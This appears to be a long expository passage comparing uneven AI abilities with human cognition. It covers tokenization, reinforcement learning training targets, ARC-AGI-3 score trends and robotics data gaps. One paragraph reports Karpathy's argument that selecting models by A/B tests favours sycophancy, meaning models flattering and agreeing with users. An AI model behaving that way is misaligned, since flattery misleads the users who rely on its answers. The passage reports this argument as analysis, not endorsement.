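Numbers allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can change how a tokenizer groups the digits without changing the sum. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of up to three digits, and their tokenizer grouped longer numbers in threes from the left. Singh and Strouse added commas, as in 8,302,080, to make the tokenizer group the digits from the right.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
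|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When the digits in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 are grouped in threes from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the matching groups in the two numbers being added: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. No group in the answer is such a sum when the digits are grouped from the left.

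The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added numbers of seven to nine digits after seeing eight solved examples. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Although these models are now old, the results are still useful as evidence of what caused the errors.

GPT-3.5 did about as well with unusual separators (8#302#080) as with commas, which suggests that commas didn't help simply because people often write large numbers with them. To test whether commas helped by adding tokens, which give a model more computing steps, Singh and Strouse tried putting spaces around the plus and equals signs, and putting separators between groups of digits counted from the left. Neither produced the same improvement.

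The mistakes also depended on where the token boundaries fell. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, so that the groups of digits no longer lined up, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time if the numbers had no commas. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, had no clear effect. When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the numbers with commas before adding them, it did almost as well as when it received them with commas.

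### How much does tokenization explain?

The effect of tokenization is harder to find in letter counting, even though it is the usual explanation for mistakes there. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words and found that errors didn't depend on how common a word or its tokens were. The models mostly made mistakes when a letter appeared more than once in a word.

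In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to count letters in strings of four to ten characters and to give the position of a letter. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time and found the position of its last occurrence 32.4% of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 89.5% and 63.1% on these tasks.

The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to whether a model counted a letter correctly, with an average correlation of −0.05. Correct counting was more strongly correlated with the length of the word (−0.21) and the number of times the letter appeared (−0.31). When GPT-4o had to find a letter's position, the best predictor of a mistake was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of about −0.25.

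Tokenization therefore explains less about counting than people commonly say, at least if the explanation is that some words are split badly. But every model in CharBench uses tokens, so the study compares only different ways of splitting words and can't show how well the same models would count if they received individual letters. The models also had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first.

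*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings are unfamiliar, but tokenizers split them into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of those. The shorter tokens could explain this advantage, which can't be due to the strings' unfamiliarity.

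### Ways around the problem

The simplest solution is for the model to spell the word out before counting. If it writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", each letter becomes a separate token. The model must still have learned how each original token is spelled, but it no longer has to count letters hidden inside tokens. Reasoning models such as o1 can do this without being prompted to.

*SubTokenTest*, by Hou, Hu and Zhang, tests this kind of skill on practical tasks such as reading tables and navigating maps made of text characters. It reports that large reasoning models made fewer mistakes but used a lot of tokens, and that beyond a certain point more reasoning made their answers worse.

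The "strawberry" question is no longer much of a test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the leading models now answer it correctly, and presents screenshots as evidence that developers trained the models on this question. Other screenshots, from November 2025, show ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini getting variants wrong, such as "strawberry" with an extra r. These screenshots are a few selected examples, and all three companies have since released newer models.

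SyntaxBench, from October 2026, is a more systematic test of eight openly available models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 27 billion weights scored 90% or more in most of the tests on four simpler tasks, such as spotting palindromes and counting the characters in a string. Accuracy at counting characters rose with size in Qwen3.5, from 69.8% with 2 billion weights to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small models of earlier generations were close to chance at counting letters, and that some answered "1" almost every time.

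Models still made many errors on harder tasks. When Larni and colleagues asked for the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another, GPT-OSS-20B got 89% right and no other model got more than 43%. The hardest task was to copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. This would be tedious for a person too, since the English documents averaged over 2,000 characters. Reasoning didn't always help. Turning on reasoning mode lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at judging palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. The test didn't include the leading commercial models, so we can't tell from it how often they make these mistakes.

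As with ciphers, a model can also write a short program to do the work, but the program has to be correct. In *StringLLM* (2024), three small models wrote programs for tasks with random strings and got 14% to 22% of the tasks right. After further training on such tasks, they got 67% to 74% right, and their scores on general tests changed little.

### Models that read bytes

The most direct solution is to remove the tokenizer and let the model read bytes. Researchers often compare such models on *CUTE* (2024), a set of tests in which a model has to spell words and insert, delete or swap letters.

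Wang and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on bytes and the other on ordinary tokens, using about the same amount of text. They then gave both some further training on tasks like those in CUTE. The byte models scored between 99.2% and 99.9%, and the token models between 69.9% and 80.8%. The smallest byte model, with about 200 million weights, beat a token model with 3 billion. The 3-billion-weight byte model was also better at reading text in images, scoring 42.4% against 34.7% on one test.

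When Wang and colleagues gave byte models and token models the same amount of computing, the token models predicted text better. The byte models did better in the CUTE comparison, but they processed about four times as many items for the same text, so some of their advantage may come from the extra computing. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), a byte model also did much better than a token model on CUTE, but neither was clearly ahead on general tests.

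Access to letters doesn't guarantee skill at changing them. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a different byte-level model with a token model on CUTE. The byte-level model was better at spelling (97.3% against 91.5%) but slightly worse at inserting letters (7.8% against 9.6%), and both scored below 2% at swapping them. Practice probably explains much of the difference between this byte-level model's 7.8% and the near-perfect scores of Wang and colleagues' models.

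Byte models also form something like tokens. When one of Wang and colleagues' models copied a string of words with the spaces removed, its middle layers drew mostly on positions near the ends of words. The researchers then changed seven of the model's 28 layers to average the bytes into groups of about four, and the model performed almost as well without retraining. Grouping letters is evidently useful, but this model can do it and still have each letter available.

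### Adults who had never learned an alphabet

The closest human parallel involves the sounds of speech. In *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*, Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979) tested 60 adults in a poor farming area of Portugal. Half couldn't read, and the other half had learned at 15 or older. Each person had to add a sound to the beginning of a word or remove one, so that "purso", for example, became "urso", the Portuguese for "bear".

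The best test items were made-up words that turned into other made-up words, because nobody could find the answer by thinking of a real word that sounds similar. The adults who could read got 72% of these right, and those who couldn't got 19%. Half of the non-readers failed every one. In a related experiment, 12 non-readers reversed the order of two syllables correctly 48% of the time but reversed single sounds only 9% of the time, so the non-readers hadn't simply misunderstood this sort of task.

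Morais, Bertelson and colleagues (1986) found the same strong difference in new groups of adults. In a review, Morais also considered experiments with readers of non-alphabetic scripts, and concluded that learning an alphabet is what makes people aware of single speech sounds. Literacy seemed to help less with dividing speech into syllables.

In both cases, someone or something can use language fluently without being able to work reliably with the smaller parts of words. The Portuguese non-readers, all at least 38, had spoken the language for decades but couldn't reliably remove the first sound from a word. A model can likewise use "strawberry" correctly and still miscount its r's. Both are limited by the units available to them, and a new way of representing words, such as an alphabet or a string of bytes, makes smaller units available.

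However, the non-readers did hear the sounds, whereas a model never receives the letters inside a token. Morais and colleagues stressed that their results concern conscious awareness, not perception, since a person must notice single sounds in some way to tell "cat" from "bat". An adult who learns the alphabet can also use it on new words, as the results with made-up words showed, but a model that has learned the letters in "raw" must still learn the letters in "berry" separately.

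The units also have different origins. People develop a sense of syllables and sounds as they learn to speak and read, and no one can replace it. Engineers choose a tokenizer before training a model, and training can't change how it splits text. But they can choose a different tokenizer for the next model, or do without one.

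## How chosen training targets raise some abilities, and how fast profiles change

After pretraining, developers choose training targets, the tasks or scores they want to improve, and train the model further on those. This is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because people choose which ability to improve. Mery and Kawecki bred flies to get better at remembering bitter fruit, and a developer can similarly train a model to get better at solving equations.

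### Rewarding the attempts that pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

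The size of the push depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The advantage is $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ for each success and $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$ for each failure.

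If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A tiny number added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.) Similarly, breeders can't select among animals that don't differ.

If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, about 90% of groups of eight attempts are mixed, meaning they contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups are mixed, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% are. This type of training therefore works best where a checker exists and the model already succeeds sometimes. Yang and colleagues had to start from an instruction-trained version of a small Llama model because the base version got no right answers in several subjects.

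Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the good steps.

### What the checkers cover

Some subjects have far more checkable problems than others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set called Guru that covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). For most subjects, a checker compared the model's final answer with a stored one. For programming, it ran the model's code and gave a reward only if every test passed. Science answers often had no fixed wording, so a small language model judged them.

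Cheng and colleagues removed problems that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts, because they offered little to learn, and problems that a strong model never solved, because many were faulty. They set a stricter standard for science, where the questions and the judging were less reliable. About 54,400 of 162,000 mathematics problems passed all the filters, compared with 3,600 of 232,000 science questions.

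The choice of training problems can produce very uneven models. Cheng and colleagues compared their larger Guru model with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% and the Guru model 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives where and owns what, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the Guru model, which had practised on such puzzles, scored 45.2%. The two models' training also differed in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

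Such training may teach a model new skills or only make its occasional successes more reliable. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. To distinguish new skills from more reliable ones, researchers can give a trained model and its base version many attempts at each problem and compare how many problems they solve at least once. On AIME, the smaller Guru model lost its lead over its base version at 64 attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. The larger model kept its lead. On zebra puzzles, both Guru models solved problems that their base versions missed even with many attempts. Cheng and colleagues warn that these comparisons also depend on how much randomness researchers allow in the models' answers.

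### Why training on one task changes another

All of a model's abilities depend on the same set of weights, so training on one task can improve or damage another. The gradient of a task's loss, written $\nabla L$, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on task A moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, with the distance set by a number $\eta$. To a first approximation, the loss on task B then changes by

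$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, a gradient of (3, 1) for task A and an $\eta$ of 0.01. If task B's gradient is (1, 2), the sum is 3 + 2 = 5 and the loss on B falls by 0.05, although the model was trained only on A. If B's gradient is (−1, 2), the sum is −3 + 2 = −1 and the loss on B rises by 0.01. If it is (−1, 3), the sum is 0 and the two tasks don't affect each other.

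This resembles the correlated response to selection in $\Delta z = G\beta$, where breeding for one ability changes another through their genetic covariance. The product of the two gradients corresponds to the covariance. Unlike biologists, who have to estimate genetic covariances from how relatives resemble each other, developers can calculate gradients directly. The gradients also change at every step, so the approximation may poorly predict the total effect of thousands of steps.

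Yang and colleagues measured these gradients during training on six subjects and compared them using the cosine, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The cosines were small, nearly all between −0.15 and 0.15. The gradients for questions about tables pointed in a similar direction to those for simulation, science and logic. The gradients for mathematics and programming pointed slightly against those for nearly every other subject, and most of all against each other.

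They also trained models on one subject at a time and tested them on the rest. Training on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. This ranking fits the gradients, but mathematics helped even though its gradients mostly conflicted with those for simulation. One reason may be that the gradients came from a different run, in which the model trained on all six subjects.

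Developers can also use gradients to decide what to train a model on next. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that favoured subjects the model was still learning from and whose gradients agreed with those of the other subjects. It spent less time on mathematics and programming than a random schedule, yet the models did about as well or better in both. Average accuracy over the six subjects rose from 31.8% to 33.9% in one small model and from 29.2% to 31.3% in another.

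Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the same idea into a general theory. Training time is limited, so effort spent on one ability leaves less for the others unless the abilities share enough structure to improve together. They predict that making a model bigger won't remove its unevenness if its training target stays narrow. The paper contains no experiments, and its measure of jaggedness can mislead because it records how much the gains differ but ignores where each ability started. Suppose a model scores 90 on one test and 50 on another, and training raises only the second score, to 90. The model's profile is now even, but this training rates as very jagged on the paper's measure.

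### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Mathematics is a popular training target because the answers are easy to check, so it matters whether the benefits extend to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training examples came from other subjects. They improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when the examples came from the same subject.

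Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning brings out what the model has already learned. They didn't vary the pretraining text to test this. Training in other subjects helped much more with easy mathematics and programming tests than with hard ones such as AIME.

Later studies disagree about how much training on mathematics helps with other subjects. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, mathematics was among the least helpful subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that it was the most helpful of four, while training on database queries made results in mathematics slightly worse. The 2026 results are mathematical guarantees about performance rather than test scores, and the two studies used different subjects. How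 far mathematics training spreads probably depends on what the model already knows and which other tasks the researchers choose.

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own attempts and got a reward for right answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives the scores in per cent, and its fine-tuning scores are from the version that did best in mathematics.

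| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics and planning, but only imitation damaged the other three abilities. Base models often fail tests by answering in the wrong form, so some of the gains may come from learning to present answers properly, but that can't easily explain the losses. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 publicly available models, although those differed in many other ways.

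The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on text it wrote itself, which changes its habits less. Huan and colleagues asked the trained models to write a resignation email and counted the tokens they chose that the base model ranked differently. The count was 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which suit a long calculation but not a resignation email.

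*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) supports this with a smaller model that learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. The model was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and it improved on four other mathematics tests only during the second stage. This is fairly near transfer, since the tests were still mathematical.

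### Who chooses the targets

Outsiders know little about how the leading companies pick their training tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave one account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. From what he hears, all the companies have teams that keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers want good test results when they release a model, so they take ideas for training tasks from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. He thinks this, together with poor generalization, could explain why models do well on tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

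Sutskever compares models with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

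His account is testimony and the story of the students is an analogy, so neither is a measurement. The analogy also doesn't show that long practice harms the first student. The second student's result is impressive because it took so little practice, which suggests a talent that will be useful elsewhere. The first student may have the same talent, but we can't infer it from a result that took 10,000 hours of practice. For the same reason, SF's digit span after hundreds of hours of practice was a poor guide to his memory. The measured results for models are more encouraging than the analogy implies, since Huan and colleagues' model improved at programming after training only on mathematics.

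Developers also train models to produce answers that people like, often using a reward model, a second network that scores answers and can replace human judges. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker did. But open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer, improved much more with a reward model, and gains from a checker levelled off whatever the training questions were. Developers can therefore train abilities that no program can check, but the result depends on the preferences and biases in the reward model.

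User approval can also shape models less directly. Karpathy argues that companies increasingly select models with A/B tests, in which they give different versions to large groups of users and compare how many people use each one every day. He thinks this favours sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. If people return more often to a version that flatters them, selecting for daily use will also select for flattery, even if nobody chose flattery as a target. Karpathy gives no figures for how much A/B tests have changed any model.

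### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

If developers can choose what to improve, a weakness in today's models may not last. The ARC-AGI tests are a good record of how quickly a weakness can disappear. The ARC Prize Foundation designs them to be easy for people and hard for AI, and has released a new version each time models have done well on the previous one.

The newest version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The best score was 0.37% in the launch figures given in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50% in the foundation's April revision of its paper.

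These percentages measure how efficiently a model played, not how many games it solved. For each level, the score is the square of the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the square of the number the model needed. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1% for that level, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. The human standard is also demanding, because it comes from the second-best of ten first-time players.

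| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard conditions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The latest figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

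The earlier versions stayed difficult for longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that scores on the first test stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. In a 2025 competition that limited computing power, the winner scored 24% on the second test. By July 2026, Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second.

Part of the weakness on ARC-AGI-3 came from the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories to save space. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. ARC Prize then tested Astra with a similar set-up, and Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

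TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this set-up even with its reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% under standard conditions with maximum reasoning. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models took the test under different conditions. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

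Keeping earlier reasoning is a general aid, much like a person's memory of previous moves, but other aids are specific to one game. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had written for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A high score with that kind of help is weak evidence that the model can learn new games.

Training aimed at the test could also explain part of the rise. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's result to better logical reasoning, but The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games had become public, and suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. This is speculation, though some indirect evidence supports it. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

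### Does a present weakness last?

Intelligence test scores are much more stable in people. But the correlations in the Scottish study compare the ranks of the same people at different ages, while the ARC-AGI-3 scores show the levels different models reached. If every company's models improved at the same speed, their ranks would stay the same even as their scores rose steeply. A closer parallel would be to rank many companies' models on a test and then check whether their successors ranked in the same order.

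ARC-AGI-3 is also unusual because its designers looked for tasks that models couldn't do. The weakness they found became famous, which gave every developer a reason to fix it. Weaknesses that nobody measures may last much longer.

A model's weights normally stay the same after release, so a weakness will probably still be there next month unless someone gives the model better tools or memory. Whether the next model will have the same weakness depends on the cause, which we can't infer from a low score. If the model only lacked practice, developers can supply it within months, if they can find a suitable checker or reward model. If the cause is something that successive models have in common, such as the use of tokens, the weakness may last until developers change that.

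The gap that Mineault and colleagues described on long tasks has lasted through several generations of models. From GPT-4 onward, as tasks get longer, leading models' success has fallen faster than people's, though differences between the people tested could explain part of this.

A second gap remained after a change that closed a closely related one. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player tries buttons for between two and 15 rounds, then names the unusual one. If the first button tried shows red, the chance that it is the unusual one rises from 25% to 37.5%. The best strategy is to try the available button most likely to be the unusual one in each round.

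A perfect player would name the right button 67.8% of the time. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both managed about 61%. Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how often each player would have been right if they had drawn the best possible conclusion from the evidence they had collected. This separated losses due to collecting poor evidence from those due to using it badly.

Longer reasoning cut the losses from using evidence badly by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and several models then used evidence as well as people or better. It cut the losses from collecting poor evidence by only 3.0 points. Every model still lost more than people did by trying the wrong buttons, and the difference was statistically clear in all but one case. One model that Guiomar and colleagues examined closely used more tokens to choose a button than to reach its final answer, so too little reasoning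 didn't explain its poor choices.

Newer models may have closed this gap. ARC-AGI-3 also rewards players for choosing informative actions, and Astra needed fewer actions than most people did. But its games are very different from the button task, so only testing newer models on that task would show whether the gap has closed.

Training can also weaken existing strengths. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model on mathematics, one on problems of mixed difficulty and the other mostly on hard ones. The second copy scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming (73.1% against 82.3%). Its HumanEval score fell sharply after about 100 training steps. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always preserve other abilities as well as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

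Commercial models can also get worse at some tasks from one version to the next. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Witness overall, and in a puzzle with common rules, its output gave the hidden rules before its first move. But it scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

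## Do evolved priors explain what is easy for people and hard for machines?

AI developers closed most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, but roboticists have spent decades trying to build a machine that can tidy a stranger's kitchen. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation for such weaknesses in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could already match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but nobody could give a machine a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He explained that animals had been evolving those abilities for hundreds of millions of years. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which seems difficult only because people haven't mastered it.

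If his argument is right, the longer evolution has worked on an ability, the harder it should be to build into a machine. People catch a ball without effort because evolved priors give them much of the solution, while an engineer has to give a machine all of it. The genomic bottleneck limits how detailed those priors can be, but short wiring rules can still encode a good deal of skill.

The rival explanation is that machines lag where recorded data are scarce. In 1988, engineers wrote many of their programs' rules by hand, which nobody can do for a skill that people use unconsciously. A modern network learns from examples instead, so it can acquire such a skill if there are enough recordings of people using it. But much of ordinary life goes unrecorded, because writers leave out what their readers already know and few people film chores such as loading a dishwasher.

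The two explanations predict the same results for many tasks, because people seldom describe the old abilities they use without thinking. Famous examples don't settle the matter either, because people remember the tasks on which a machine surprised them and forget the many that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. A fair test needs abilities for which the explanations predict different results.

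### Old abilities with plenty of data

| Ability | Evolutionary history | Data for machines | If age decides | If data decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing faces | Old | Plentiful | Hard | Easy |
| Following speech | Old hearing, newer language | Plentiful | Fairly hard | Easy |
| Walking | Very old | Plentiful in simulation | Very hard | Easy |
| Handling objects | Old, but newer than walking | Scarce | Hard | Hard |
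| Reading a clock | None | Few labelled examples | Easy | Hard |
| Programming | None | Plentiful | Easy | Easy |

Face recognition is a good test because the ability is evolutionarily old and programs have millions of photographs to learn from. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested how well people and programs could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. The newest program, from 2017, did better than the median forensic examiner.

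Results for speech recognition are similar. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported that a Microsoft system transcribed telephone calls about as accurately as professional transcribers did, and that both got nearly 6% of the words wrong.

Machines therefore mastered two old abilities early, recognizing faces and speech, which is strong evidence that an ability's age doesn't decide how hard it is for machines. But they needed far more experience than people do. FaceNet, a Google system from 2015, learned from at least 100 million photographs of about 8 million people. Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) estimated in *How many faces do people know?* that a typical person knows about 5,000 faces. OpenAI's speech system Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings, or about 78 years of continuous listening. Evolved priors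 may better explain why people need so little experience than what machines can eventually learn.

Clock reading is the opposite case, a recent skill with little suitable training data. Photographs of clocks are common, but their captions rarely give the time, and advertisers usually set watches to about ten past ten. The best model in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* did far worse than people, which fits the data explanation better than Moravec's. But reading a clock also requires judging the angles of two thin hands, so part of the difficulty may lie in an older visual ability.

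Some results fit both explanations, so they can't help us choose between them. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* describes WorldVQA, a test in which models have to name exactly what a picture shows, such as a breed of dog. The models did better with brands and sports than with nature, probably because brands and sports appear more often online. But we would also expect more trouble with plants and animals than with logos if Moravec's argument is right.

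### Robots that walk but can't tidy up

If abilities that evolved earlier were harder to build into robots, walking would be harder to build than handling objects. Four-limbed animals have walked on land for more than 300 million years, while the grasping hands of primates are much younger.

Walking has proved easier, largely because robots can practise it in simulation. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in 20, and what they learned also worked on a real robot. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) took a similar robot on an hour-long hike in the Alps. It finished in the time recommended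 on signposts for human hikers.

A simulator of walking mainly has to accurately model the contact between a few hard feet and the ground. Folding a shirt is much harder to simulate, because cloth bends, slips and touches itself in ways that depend on small details. Developers therefore need recordings of real robots or people handling objects, and these are scarce.

Robots have no training data comparable to the text used to train large language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025). He calculated that a person reading 230 words a minute without a break would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, which is about 12 trillion words.

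Companies are collecting more data. The robotics company Generalist announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That total is about 31 years of experience, or one three-thousandth of Goldberg's figure. At the same weekly rate, the company would need roughly another 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data, though it could speed up by adding robots and people. An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects also aren't equally informative, so the ratio shows only the scale of the shortage.

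More video may not be enough to teach robots dexterity, because video doesn't record touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and images before networks learned from those recordings, but there is no similar tradition of recording touch. His argument supports the data explanation, but it also gives evolution a role, because the receptors evolved.

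Models have progressed faster on the parts of household work that photographs can capture. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws floor plans of 50 flats from about 20 photographs of each. On a scale from 0 (random plans) to 1 (perfect plans), Gemini 4 Carbon and people both score 0.586. But people normally learn a flat's layout by walking through it, so working from photographs may put them at a disadvantage.

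Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench* (2025) had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner to do physical errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. The models tested are now a year old.

### Do models lack core knowledge?

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies are born with core knowledge, a few basic systems for understanding objects, space, number and other agents. By three or four months, babies look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished, as if they expected it to still be there.

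Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested whether models that process images have similar knowledge. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, ordered by the stage of childhood in which the psychologist Jean Piaget thought each developed. In one type of question, somebody hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. Twenty people recruited online averaged 87.0%, and the best of 230 models, OpenAI's o1, averaged 74.9%.

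| Ability (per cent correct) | People | o1 | GPT-4o | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88.1 | 57.0 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Working out what somebody else can see | 92.0 | 55.2 | 43.1 | 83.3 |
| Understanding what somebody intends | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 30.7 |
| Choosing and using tools | 91.9 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 94.8 |

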